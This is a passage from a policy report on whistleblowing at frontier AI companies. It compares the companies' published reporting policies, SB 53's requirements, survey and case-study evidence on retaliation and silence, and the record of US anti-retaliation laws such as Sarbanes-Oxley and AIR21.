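OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. This is far broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the process is weaker. OpenAI encourages staff to raise such concerns in ordinary meetings first. If they escalate one, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can then close the matter or send it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.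 It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

Suppose the San Francisco engineer worked under this policy. If she reported that nobody had looked for other routes to the internet, the compliance team could find that her manager knew the risk and chose to accept it, and close the matter. The policy would not delay the test while the team reviewed her report. If she instead described the same facts as her manager deliberately breaking a company safety rule, they would count as misconduct, and she would get an investigator and a deadline.

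OpenAI's Integrity Line lets the compliance team exchange messages with people who report anonymously, and OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify them. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith or refuses to take part in misconduct. Someone who refuses work on grounds of conscience is therefore protected only if the work breaks a law or a company rule. The policy offers no appeal to people who report or to those who refuse.

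OpenAI's policy lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. Its examples include Congress, regulators and the California Attorney General, who can receive reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. Outside the EU, the policy gives no similar freedom to contact the press or private safety groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked whether companies protected external disclosures, such as those to regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI answered "full", but the note it added, which mentioned only government agencies, describes the policy more accurately.

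### Anthropic's published policy

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It has not published its broader internal policy on breaches of law and other misconduct.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's reporting procedure. Employees and board members can file reports, and apparently outside research partners can too. They can stay anonymous by using NAVEX, an external reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to the company's president instead. Both are senior executives with an interest in the company's success.

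Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

The Future of Life Institute gave the policy full marks for anonymous two-way communication, for the expertise and resources of its investigators and for explaining the right to report externally. It gave no marks for deadlines, appeals or protecting disclosures to the media. Anthropic told the institute that its employment and severance agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators.

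The drawback of tying a channel to a company's own safety rules is that the company can change the rules. The institute's reviewers criticised the third version of Anthropic's RSP for retreating from the company's commitments to pause development. Employees cannot report conduct as a breach if the new version allows it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers publish less. Google has a public code of conduct that sets out where employees and contractors can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that this counted as a public whistleblowing policy, but the institute disagrees because the detailed policies are internal. Judging by Google DeepMind's answers, which outsiders cannot check, those policies are the most generous of all. They promise an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within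 90, and they let the whistleblower go to regulators or other outsiders if the company misses these deadlines.

Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but keeps the full text internal. In mid-2026 it was still developing a separate process for AI risks. Through it, staff will be able to report anonymously to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

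xAI has published no policy. Its 2025 answers describe one that covers only breaches of law, names no specific forms of retaliation and protects external reports only to regulators. An xAI engineer who saw a lawful but dangerous project would therefore get no help from it.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Dangers that break no law | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Covered | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct |
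| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches | Covered, according to the company | None published |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Covered, according to the company | 7, 30 and 90 days, according to the company |
| Meta | Code of conduct | Covered, according to the company | None published |
| xAI | No policy | Not covered, by its 2025 answers | None, by its 2025 answers |

None of the five companies publishes figures on what happens to reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among the large companies that are more open about their whistleblowing systems, and some of these companies publish annual statistics.

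The institute also scores each policy out of ten, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Small differences between these scores mean little. For example, OpenAI received zero for two-way anonymous communication, although its policy promises it, and full marks there would raise its average to 5.6, the same as Google's. The institute gives credit for promises made in survey answers, which a company can make without telling its own staff.

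### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymously reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. OpenAI was the only known large frontier developer in January 2026, so it is the clearest test of this requirement.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the company meets the core requirements of an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation and the right to report externally. OpenAI also appears to let all staff use the channel, so an engineer does not have to work out whether she is a "covered employee" before using it.

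OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates and quarterly reports that the law requires, or the annual notice telling employees about their rights. AIWI also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It accepts that OpenAI may do these things without writing them down, but employees decide whether to report based on what they can read. The missing monthly update matters most for AI safety concerns, which have no other deadline. An engineer who hears nothing for two months cannot tell whether anyone is still reviewing her warning.

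The other companies are harder to judge because the law may not apply to some of them and most keep their procedures private. Meta's planned process uses SB 53's wording about a "specific and substantial danger", so the law may be influencing companies' procedures.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

The best general evidence for internal channels comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who compared companies' records of internal reports with the lawsuits and settlements that followed. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. AIWI (2025) has cited this result in its own campaign.

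Internal reports and lawsuits move in opposite directions, even though more wrongdoing at a company should lead to more of both. This suggests that a high number of reports is a sign that staff trust the channel, and that managers fix some problems before they reach a court.

The study cannot prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random, and a well-run company may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits also measure legal trouble, not harm to the public. A company that settled complaints quietly, or frightened people out of suing, would look good on this measure too. An AI danger that breaks no law may lead to no fine, so the result is weak evidence about whether managers would delay a dangerous model.

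Companies can fairly use the study to argue for good internal channels, but not for restricting external ones, because it did not compare companies that allowed employees to report outside with companies that punished them for it.

Internal reporting can also be risky. According to SEC figures cited in AIWI's article on Anthropic's policy, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. If the 75% figure held for all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. The real ratio is uncertain because the two figures describe different groups. Part of the difference may be that employers cannot punish reports they do not know about.

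An internal channel can benefit the company and the public but still be dangerous for the person who uses it, and the law can increase that danger. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, do not protect people who report internally but not to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, therefore advises insiders to be wary of internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

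### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025 AIWI began pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well those policies work. More than 35 people signed on, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. Of the six companies AIWI targeted, only OpenAI had published its policy at the time. Anthropic became the second to do so.

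The campaign mainly argues that nobody can judge or improve a system they cannot see. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. The trade-secret argument is weak here because a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and rights, not training methods.

Companies can still object that a published policy proves little, because a firm could publish an excellent policy and ignore it, while another treats its staff well under a policy it never publishes. Publishing also takes time, and readers may misread the text. These objections are fair, and they are reasons not to judge a company by its policy alone. But they do not justify secrecy, because employees choosing between job offers would still learn something from the policy.

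One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that he had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name it because he was still trying to work with it privately. Without seeing the letter, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had a reasonable complaint, for instance about how the campaign approached its staff. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

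OpenAI responded more constructively. AIWI sent it a detailed review of the 2024 policy, and the 2026 version wholly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the review, so the changes cannot all be attributed to AIWI.

### Leak tracing

Anonymous channels work only if employees believe the company will not try to identify them. A report that OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks makes this harder to believe, though the report rests on one anonymous source, according to AIWI. The report led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to call for transparency, and legal scholars raised questions about California labour law.

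OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding out who leaks its secrets. Its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct and asks staff to report misconduct, so the Integrity Line receives complaints about leakers as well as safety warnings. The reported search concerned news stories, and nobody has alleged that the company used the tool on Integrity Line reports.

But the same method could work there. Removing the metadata hides where a message came from, but the content can still reveal what its author knew. If six people saw a test result, an anonymous report that quotes it must come from one of them or someone they told, and a tool that can read internal messages might narrow the list further. Debevoise advises employers to protect anonymity throughout an investigation, and to keep a known whistleblower's identity from colleagues who do not need to know it. OpenAI could reassure its staff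 by promising in the policy never to use such tools to identify people who report in good faith.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. AIWI points out that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they say so explicitly, so a dismissed engineer would usually have to rely on a statute.

A whistleblower might struggle to see what the company found when it investigated her report. Debevoise notes that hiring outside lawyers can strengthen a company's claim of legal privilege over an investigation, which would let it withhold the lawyers' communications from a court. AIWI criticises OpenAI for not ruling out such a claim against a whistleblower. Employers need confidential legal advice too, but a company could promise to release the factual findings while keeping the advice private.

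Companies' conduct can also undercut their written policies. Meta's policy scores reasonably well, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces $50,000 for each breach. Meta responds that she signed the agreement when she left. OpenAI fired three safety researchers and says they broke its rules. Koch and two co-authors argued that the firings exposed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves.

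Figures on outcomes would give employees better evidence about internal channels than promises and anecdotes do. Anthropic has come closest to providing them. It has committed to monitoring its RSP policy and having it reviewed internally and externally, and has informally shared some information on how much staff use its reporting system with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But it has not committed to publishing regular results. Yearly totals would reveal no trade secrets and, as with the defence funds, need not identify anyone.

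If a company with 3,000 staff receives five reports a year, it may have few problems or a channel that nobody trusts. An engineer could better judge which is true before using the channel if she also knew what share of the people who reported gave their names, what share saw their report lead to a change, and what share later complained of retaliation.

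## How far fear of retaliation keeps engineers silent

Much of the case for stronger laws and defence funds assumes that fear of retaliation keeps many people quiet. Two rates are relevant: how often employers punish people who report, and how often witnesses say nothing because they expect punishment. One can be low while the other is high. For example, a company that publicly punished one critic might never have to punish another, because nobody else would speak.

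### How often employers punish whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker answered 58 questions about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours per case.

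The results are ranges because some answers remained unclear. At least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation, or 20 (67%) if the three unclear cases also involved it.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
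| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Thirty cases leave a wide margin of error. If 17 of the 30 involved retaliation, the share across the full lists could plausibly be between about 40% and 73%.

The way people get onto such lists is a bigger problem. Selecting well-known cases probably raises the retaliation figure, because newspapers take more interest in an engineer who lost her job than in one whose manager thanked her. Anonymous sources, whom employers cannot easily punish, also seldom become well known, and only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All 30 reports succeeded, which may lower the figure, since an employer may find it easier to punish someone whose warning nobody believed.

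The mix of employers also differs from that of the technology industry. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases and intelligence work for 20%, and an intelligence officer who leaks secrets risks prison. But three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies, including John Michael Gavitt, who exposed GE Aircraft Engines, and Arnold Gundersen, who exposed Nuclear Energy Services.

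In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello studied a narrower group, the 26 drug-industry whistleblowers whose stress and financial losses Bankhead described. All of them had filed a lawsuit, so the study leaves out people who gave up after an early punishment and those who never spoke up.

Surveys of ordinary workers avoid the bias towards famous cases. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit, has run the best-known one since 1994. In its latest US survey of more than 2,800 employees, 49% of those who reported misconduct believed they had faced retaliation (ECI, 2025). *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (ECI, 2023), with 75,495 respondents, gives a median of 46% across 42 countries.

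These figures are close to Beri and Baker's, but they probably describe milder treatment. ECI counts anything the worker regards as retaliation, from a colleague's coldness to dismissal. Workers may also blame their reporting for a poor appraisal they would have received anyway. On the other hand, the global survey covered only people working at least 20 hours a week, so someone who had lost a job for reporting and not yet found another could not take part.

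ECI's earlier research found that the first act of retaliation comes within three weeks of the report, and that further acts usually follow over the next 12 months or longer. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule that would presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days. It would therefore cover the first acts but not a promotion refused ten months later.

In the earlier calculation of whether an engineer should disclose, q, the chance of retaliation, should count only dismissal, because only dismissal would lead to the $1.5 million loss. About half of those who report think they suffered for it, but the 20% to 30% of Beri and Baker's sample who suffered unjust dismissal are a better guide to q, though still an uncertain one. Lowering q from 40% to 25% improves the engineer's balance from −$360,000 to −$135,000, which is still negative, so she stays silent.

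### How many witnesses say nothing

In ECI's US survey, 64% of the employees who saw misconduct in 2023 reported it, down from 71% in 2020 and 75% in 2017. The median across the 42 countries surveyed was higher, at 72%. So the share of witnesses who did not report was 36% in the US and 28% at the median.

Other surveys found lower reporting rates. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell's analysis for the polling company Gallup, put the rate at 40%, seven percentage points lower than before the pandemic. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions*, based on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that half of witnesses did not report what they saw. Ethisphere sells compliance services, so it benefits when employers worry about this problem.

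Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. In a survey for Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, 22% of respondents had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct, according to the firm's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) gives a figure of 25%, from a survey of more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute. ECI's global figure was 65%, based on a list of 26 kinds of misconduct. The list may remind people of minor incidents that are easy to mention to a manager, which would raise both the number of witnesses and the share who report.

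The *Global Integrity Report* from EY, the accounting and consulting firm, found that 19% of employees had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, and 16% had suffered retaliation or seen someone else suffer it. These percentages are much lower than ECI's, but they appear to cover all employees, while ECI's cover witnesses and people who reported. As shares of all employees, ECI's US figures are similar to EY's: 17% saw misconduct and stayed silent, and 14% reported it and perceived retaliation.

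Senior people may be more reluctant to report than junior ones. In EY's survey, 43% of board members had kept a concern to themselves. Board members learn of more problems, so they have more chances to stay quiet, but they also have more to lose. Both explanations could apply to a senior engineer at an AI company who holds millions of dollars in shares.

But employees may stay silent for reasons other than fear. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) reported that 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm when considering whether to report, and 24% did not trust their employer to keep the report confidential. The table is based on the assumption that the 62% also holds for the people who stayed silent.

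| Out of 100 workers who saw misconduct | United States | 42 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reported it | 64 | 72 |
| Reported it and perceived retaliation | 31 | 33 |
| Stayed silent | 36 | 28 |
| Stayed silent and saw a personal risk | 22 | 17 |
| Stayed silent and saw no personal risk | 14 | 11 |

Fear would then contribute to the silence of roughly a fifth of all witnesses. The share who stay silent only because of fear could be smaller, since people who see a risk may also have other reasons to stay quiet. It could also be larger, because people who stayed silent were probably more afraid than average.

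Fear of retaliation does not seem to be the only cause of silence. In the United States, reporting fell between 2020 and 2023 even though retaliation also fell. Countries with more retaliation do not always have less reporting, either. In an older edition of ECI's *Global Workplace Survey*, India had the highest rates of both reporting (82%) and retaliation (74%).

Fear could still be harmful despite these patterns. Cautious workers may report only the safest cases, in which few managers would retaliate, so the measured retaliation rate falls along with reporting. Where most people report, more of them will have accused someone powerful, which may raise the measured rate.

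People are also poor judges of what they would do. According to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct if they saw it, but fewer than half of those who do see it report it. Ethisphere names fear of retaliation as the main reason. Uncertainty may also explain part of the gap, because employees answering a survey question about misconduct are told that something wrong took place, whereas an engineer looking at a strange test result has to decide that for herself.

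### Lawsuits and dismissals at technology companies

Technology workers also judge the risk by what happens to people they know or read about. Companies often dispute these accounts of retaliation, and courts have resolved few of them.

Devin Kim was one of the first people hired in 2024 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and he soon rose to a leading position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegations that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected safeguards for the Grok chatbot. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to requests for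 comment, and no court had tested the claims when eWeek published *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

According to the lawsuit, xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Kim lost his job, and this wording instead fits California's protection for people who report lawbreaking. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so the dismissal did not end his career in the field.

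OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026 after she opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company denies that it fired her for her opposition, and she denies the misconduct it accused her of. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will draw their own conclusions from that. But without proof, her colleagues may be afraid of retaliation that did not happen.

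Two of the cases concern Tesla. Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, reported on a lawsuit in which a dismissed manager alleges that the company overextended the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. Lukasz Krupski, who worked for Tesla in Norway, has more support for his account because he has won two legal cases. AIWI's *Case Studies* also lists a recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes of his case, but does not show that his disclosures caused it. AIWI did not ask Tesla or any of the other companies in its collection for their side.

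In 2020, after Google blocked Timnit Gebru's paper on the risks of large language models, she set conditions for staying at the company. Google rejected them and said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her. A colleague deciding whether to fight for a paper might not care much about the difference, because either way Gebru was out of a job soon after she objected.

Shane Jones still works at Microsoft after warning regulators and the public about its image generator. His case shows that a technology worker can go outside the company and keep the job. He may still have been penalized in ways that are hard for outsiders to see, such as a missed promotion or a less interesting assignment.

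These six cases cannot show how often speaking up leads to retaliation, because people whose employers listened and did not retaliate have no reason to sue, and reporters have little reason to write about them.

Dismissals can also affect people who were never at risk. The Associated Press reported that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the beginning of October 2026 accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI defended the dismissals by citing a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, its staff saw the dismissals but not the evidence, so they may have become more cautious about speaking out.

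Some Anthropic staff have spoken more openly. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Jacob Coxon left in September, warning publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. The contrast may reflect a difference between the companies, a change in the industry or the temperament of two people. Agreeing with a general warning is also safer than disclosing a fault in a particular model.

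### What AI company staff say

General surveys may be a poor guide to engineers at AI companies. These engineers earn far more than most workers and hold much of their wealth in shares, but many could quickly find another well-paid job. They often worry about dangers that no rule forbids, while ECI asks about breaches of the law or of an employer's standards.

AIWI and Coventry University developed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with AIWI as the designer. It takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover whether people have concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. As of June 2026, the report had not been published.

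People who are afraid to report a concern may also be afraid to answer a survey like this about it. AIWI has tried to reduce this fear by collecting no IP addresses and making every question optional, including the one about the employer's name. To keep out impostors, it also includes questions that only someone inside these companies is likely to answer correctly. Even so, people with a grievance may be the most willing to take part. The results could describe the obstacles well but still give an unreliable figure for how many people face them.

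In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, one person, quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing. AIWI campaigns for better protection, and its interviews do not show how common such views are.

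If many engineers expect subtle consequences, a law against retaliation may not reassure them. A court can examine the date of a dismissal and the decision behind it. It is much harder to prove that a manager stopped inviting someone to important meetings, or gave the best project to somebody else, because of a report. Such treatment costs the employee far less than dismissal but may seem much more likely. In the earlier calculation, a 60% chance of losing $200,000 in slower promotion and smaller share grants would cost $120,000 on average, as much as an 8% chance of losing $1.5 million.

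#### The rise in anonymous disclosures

AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases, 16 of them about AI safety, between March 2025 and February 2026. It says anonymous disclosures in that year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over almost a decade.

AIWI's collection shows that anonymous disclosure is common at AI companies, but not how fast it is growing. AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and the wider technology industry but has published only six named ones, so its totals partly depend on which cases it chose. It relied on press reports, and journalists were writing much more about AI by 2025. Some of the sources were also not company insiders. The case about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic drew on senior government officials, and the one about OpenAI's subpoenas involved nonprofit leaders who gave their names.

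A rise in anonymous disclosures would also be ambiguous evidence of fear, because people who hide their names expect retaliation but have still spoken. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days. More than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Anonymity reduced the silence if these sources would otherwise have kept quiet, but if they would otherwise have spoken openly, fear prevented readers from judging who they were or questioning them.

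### Futility, loyalty and doubt

Beri and Baker recorded what had discouraged each of the 30 whistleblowers before they came forward. They had less evidence on this than on retaliation, as the "Unclear" column shows.

| What discouraged the whistleblower | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
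| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases and possibly as many as 83%. Doubt that anyone would act was about as common (40% to 83%), as was fear of losing social standing (47% to 77%). The sample is too small for differences of one or two cases to be meaningful.

All of these people eventually spoke, so the table lists obstacles they overcame and cannot show which obstacle stops most people. To correct for this, Beri and Baker also gathered information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet, but they considered it too sparse and imprecise to publish separately.

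At least 87% of the 30 who spoke out had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Kesselheim and colleagues found that the main motives of their 26 whistleblowers were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law offered them a share of any money recovered. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, and Beri and Baker tried to allow for that by using several accounts of each case. Even then, they could clearly establish that only 7% of the sample had acted from moral motives alone.

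If speaking out is risky, we would expect those who do it to have strong moral motives, because people who care only a little about the problem would decide that it is not worth the trouble. The finding therefore does not mean that fear is unimportant to most employees.

#### Belief that nothing will change

The belief that reporting is futile adds to the effect of fear, as the earlier calculation shows. The engineer valued a successful report at $1 million, stood to lose $1.5 million through retaliation and would bear $60,000 in costs whatever happened. The table shows how much risk of retaliation she would accept at different levels of confidence that her report would succeed.

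| Chance that someone acts on her report | Highest chance of retaliation she would accept |
|---|---|
| 5% | None: she stays silent even if she is completely safe |
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 36% |

Engineers who expect nobody to act on their concerns will stay silent even if the law protects them perfectly from retaliation, while those who think action is likely will take a considerable risk to speak up. Two colleagues with the same fear can therefore make different choices, and each might sincerely tell a survey that fear was the reason.

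ECI's data fit this account but cannot separate the two causes. In organisations with a weak "speak-up culture", 61% of witnesses reported misconduct, compared with 82% where the culture was strong. But ECI's measure of culture combines freedom from fear with whether managers listen, and either could explain the 21-point gap. The gap could also arise because people whose reports were ignored then rate their employer's culture poorly.

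The technology cases suggest that engineers, too, stay silent partly because they think reporting problems is useless. Most of the people in AIWI's named cases went to regulators or the public after internal reports had failed. Colleagues who saw this could just as easily have concluded that internal reports are useless as that they are dangerous.

#### Loyalty and social pressure

Loyalty to the employer seems a minor obstacle in Beri and Baker's sample, where only two people hesitated because they might harm the organisation. The sample probably understates how often loyalty keeps people silent, because the most loyal employees never become famous whistleblowers.

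Loyalty may influence where people report more than whether they report at all. Half of the 30 made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

Pressure from colleagues is harder to dismiss because it was present in almost half of the cases. Beri and Baker think it could be especially strong in AI, where researchers at rival companies often know one another socially. An engineer who reports a project may lose friends as well as her job, and moving to a competitor may not get her away from the people she has angered. Laws and defence funds can do little about these social consequences.

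#### Doubt about one's own judgement

Uncertainty about whether something is wrong may be the least visible cause of silence, because researchers tend to leave out people who are unsure. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. ECI's surveys count workers as witnesses only if they judged that they had seen a violation. Someone who noticed a worrying result but decided it was probably nothing appears in neither source.

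AI engineers are probably more often in doubt than accountants who discover false invoices. An engineer may have to judge what a model could do outside a test, which experts disagree about. If she thinks she has only an even chance of being right, she should halve her estimate of the chance that her report does any good. In the example above, that estimate would fall from 30% to 15%, and the highest risk of retaliation she would accept would fall from 16% to 6%.

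Some of this silence is useful, because many worries turn out to have an innocent explanation. Silence does harm when people with good evidence cannot find out how strong it is. A colleague can sometimes tell them, but may share the company's blind spots. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders clarify a concern anonymously before deciding what to do.

Seeking a second opinion can be risky too. An engineer who knows that OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute over their outside contacts may decide it is unsafe to ask an outsider whether her doubts are justified, and so may never become sure enough to report them.

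## Whether laws against retaliation protect people in practice

US law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems since 1978, aviation workers since 2000 and employees of listed companies since 2002. The Labor Department enforces all three laws through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA rarely rules for the worker, but its rulings don't cover settlements, court cases or employers who decided not to retaliate, so a low win rate does not by itself prove that the laws fail.

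### How a federal claim proceeds

AIR21, an aviation law that Congress passed in 2000, is the model for many later ones. Anand, Karlan and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a Supreme Court appeal for a dismissed bank analyst, list six laws that borrow its rules of proof, in areas including finance, railways, trucking and tax. A claim can go through five stages:

1. The worker complains to OSHA, within 90 days of the retaliation under AIR21, or 180 days under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the nuclear law.
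2. OSHA checks that the complaint meets the law's basic requirements, asks the employer for a written answer and lets the worker reply. Investigators may then interview witnesses, collect documents and offer mediation.
3. OSHA dismisses the complaint or finds reasonable cause to believe it. In the second case it can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.
4. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department judge who considers the evidence afresh.
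5. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, and then to a federal court of appeals.

Some laws also let workers leave this process and start again in an ordinary federal court if the department takes too long. Sarbanes-Oxley allows this after 180 days without a final decision and the nuclear law after a year, but AIR21 does not allow it.

The burden of proof resembles that of SB 53 and the proposed federal AI bill. The worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action, and the employer then needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Congress wrote this test for federal employees in 1989 because it thought the courts were asking too much of them. Courts had required them to prove that their report was a "significant", "motivating", "substantial" or "predominant" factor.

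The choice of test can decide a close case. A judge might think that the San Francisco engineer's warning probably played some part in her dismissal, but that there was a 60% chance the company would have dismissed her anyway. If the law required her to prove that the warning made the difference, she would lose, because the chance that it did is only 40%. She would win under AIR21's test, because she has shown that the warning contributed, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway falls short of clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers often take to mean about 75%.

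### The Sarbanes-Oxley record

Advocates had high hopes for Sarbanes-Oxley. One law professor called it the most important whistleblower protection law in the world, while lawyers for employers complained that it went too far. Moberly tested these expectations by collecting every decision that OSHA and the administrative law judges made in the law's first three years, more than 700 in all.

OSHA received Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from 491 employees. It ruled on 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges ruled on 93 cases and found for the employee in six, or 6.5%. Whistleblowers under AIR21, an aviation law, won 9.8% of OSHA's rulings over a similar period, even though both laws used the same test.

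Most employees who lost never got a ruling on whether their employer had retaliated. Two-thirds of those who lost before OSHA, and 95% of those who lost before a judge, failed because they had broken a procedural rule or because the law did not cover their situation. Some worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, and others had reported fraud in general instead of fraud on shareholders. The law then allowed only 90 days to complain, and missing that deadline was the reason for 18% of losses before OSHA and a third of losses before judges.

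Moberly also found signs that OSHA misapplied the burden of proof. Employees won only 10.7% of the cases in which OSHA considered whether their report had led to the punishment, compared with 55.6% of the cases in which judges considered the same question. But judges reached that question in only about nine cases, and those may have been unusually strong.

Congress and the courts later removed several of these obstacles. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act lengthened the deadline to 180 days, extended the law to subsidiaries and guaranteed the right to a jury trial. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also protected employees of a listed company's private contractors. If technical obstacles had been the main problem, OSHA should have found for employees more often after these changes.

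It did not. The table compares Moberly's figures with OSHA's combined statistics for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Section 211 is the nuclear law.

| How complaints to OSHA ended | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002–2005 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 | AIR21, 2018–2023 | Section 211, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 491 | 803 | 484 | 159 |
| OSHA found for the worker | 2.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| The parties settled | 11.6% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 27.0% |
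| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 70.9% | 58.0% | 68.2% | 57.2% |
| The worker withdrew | 14.7% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
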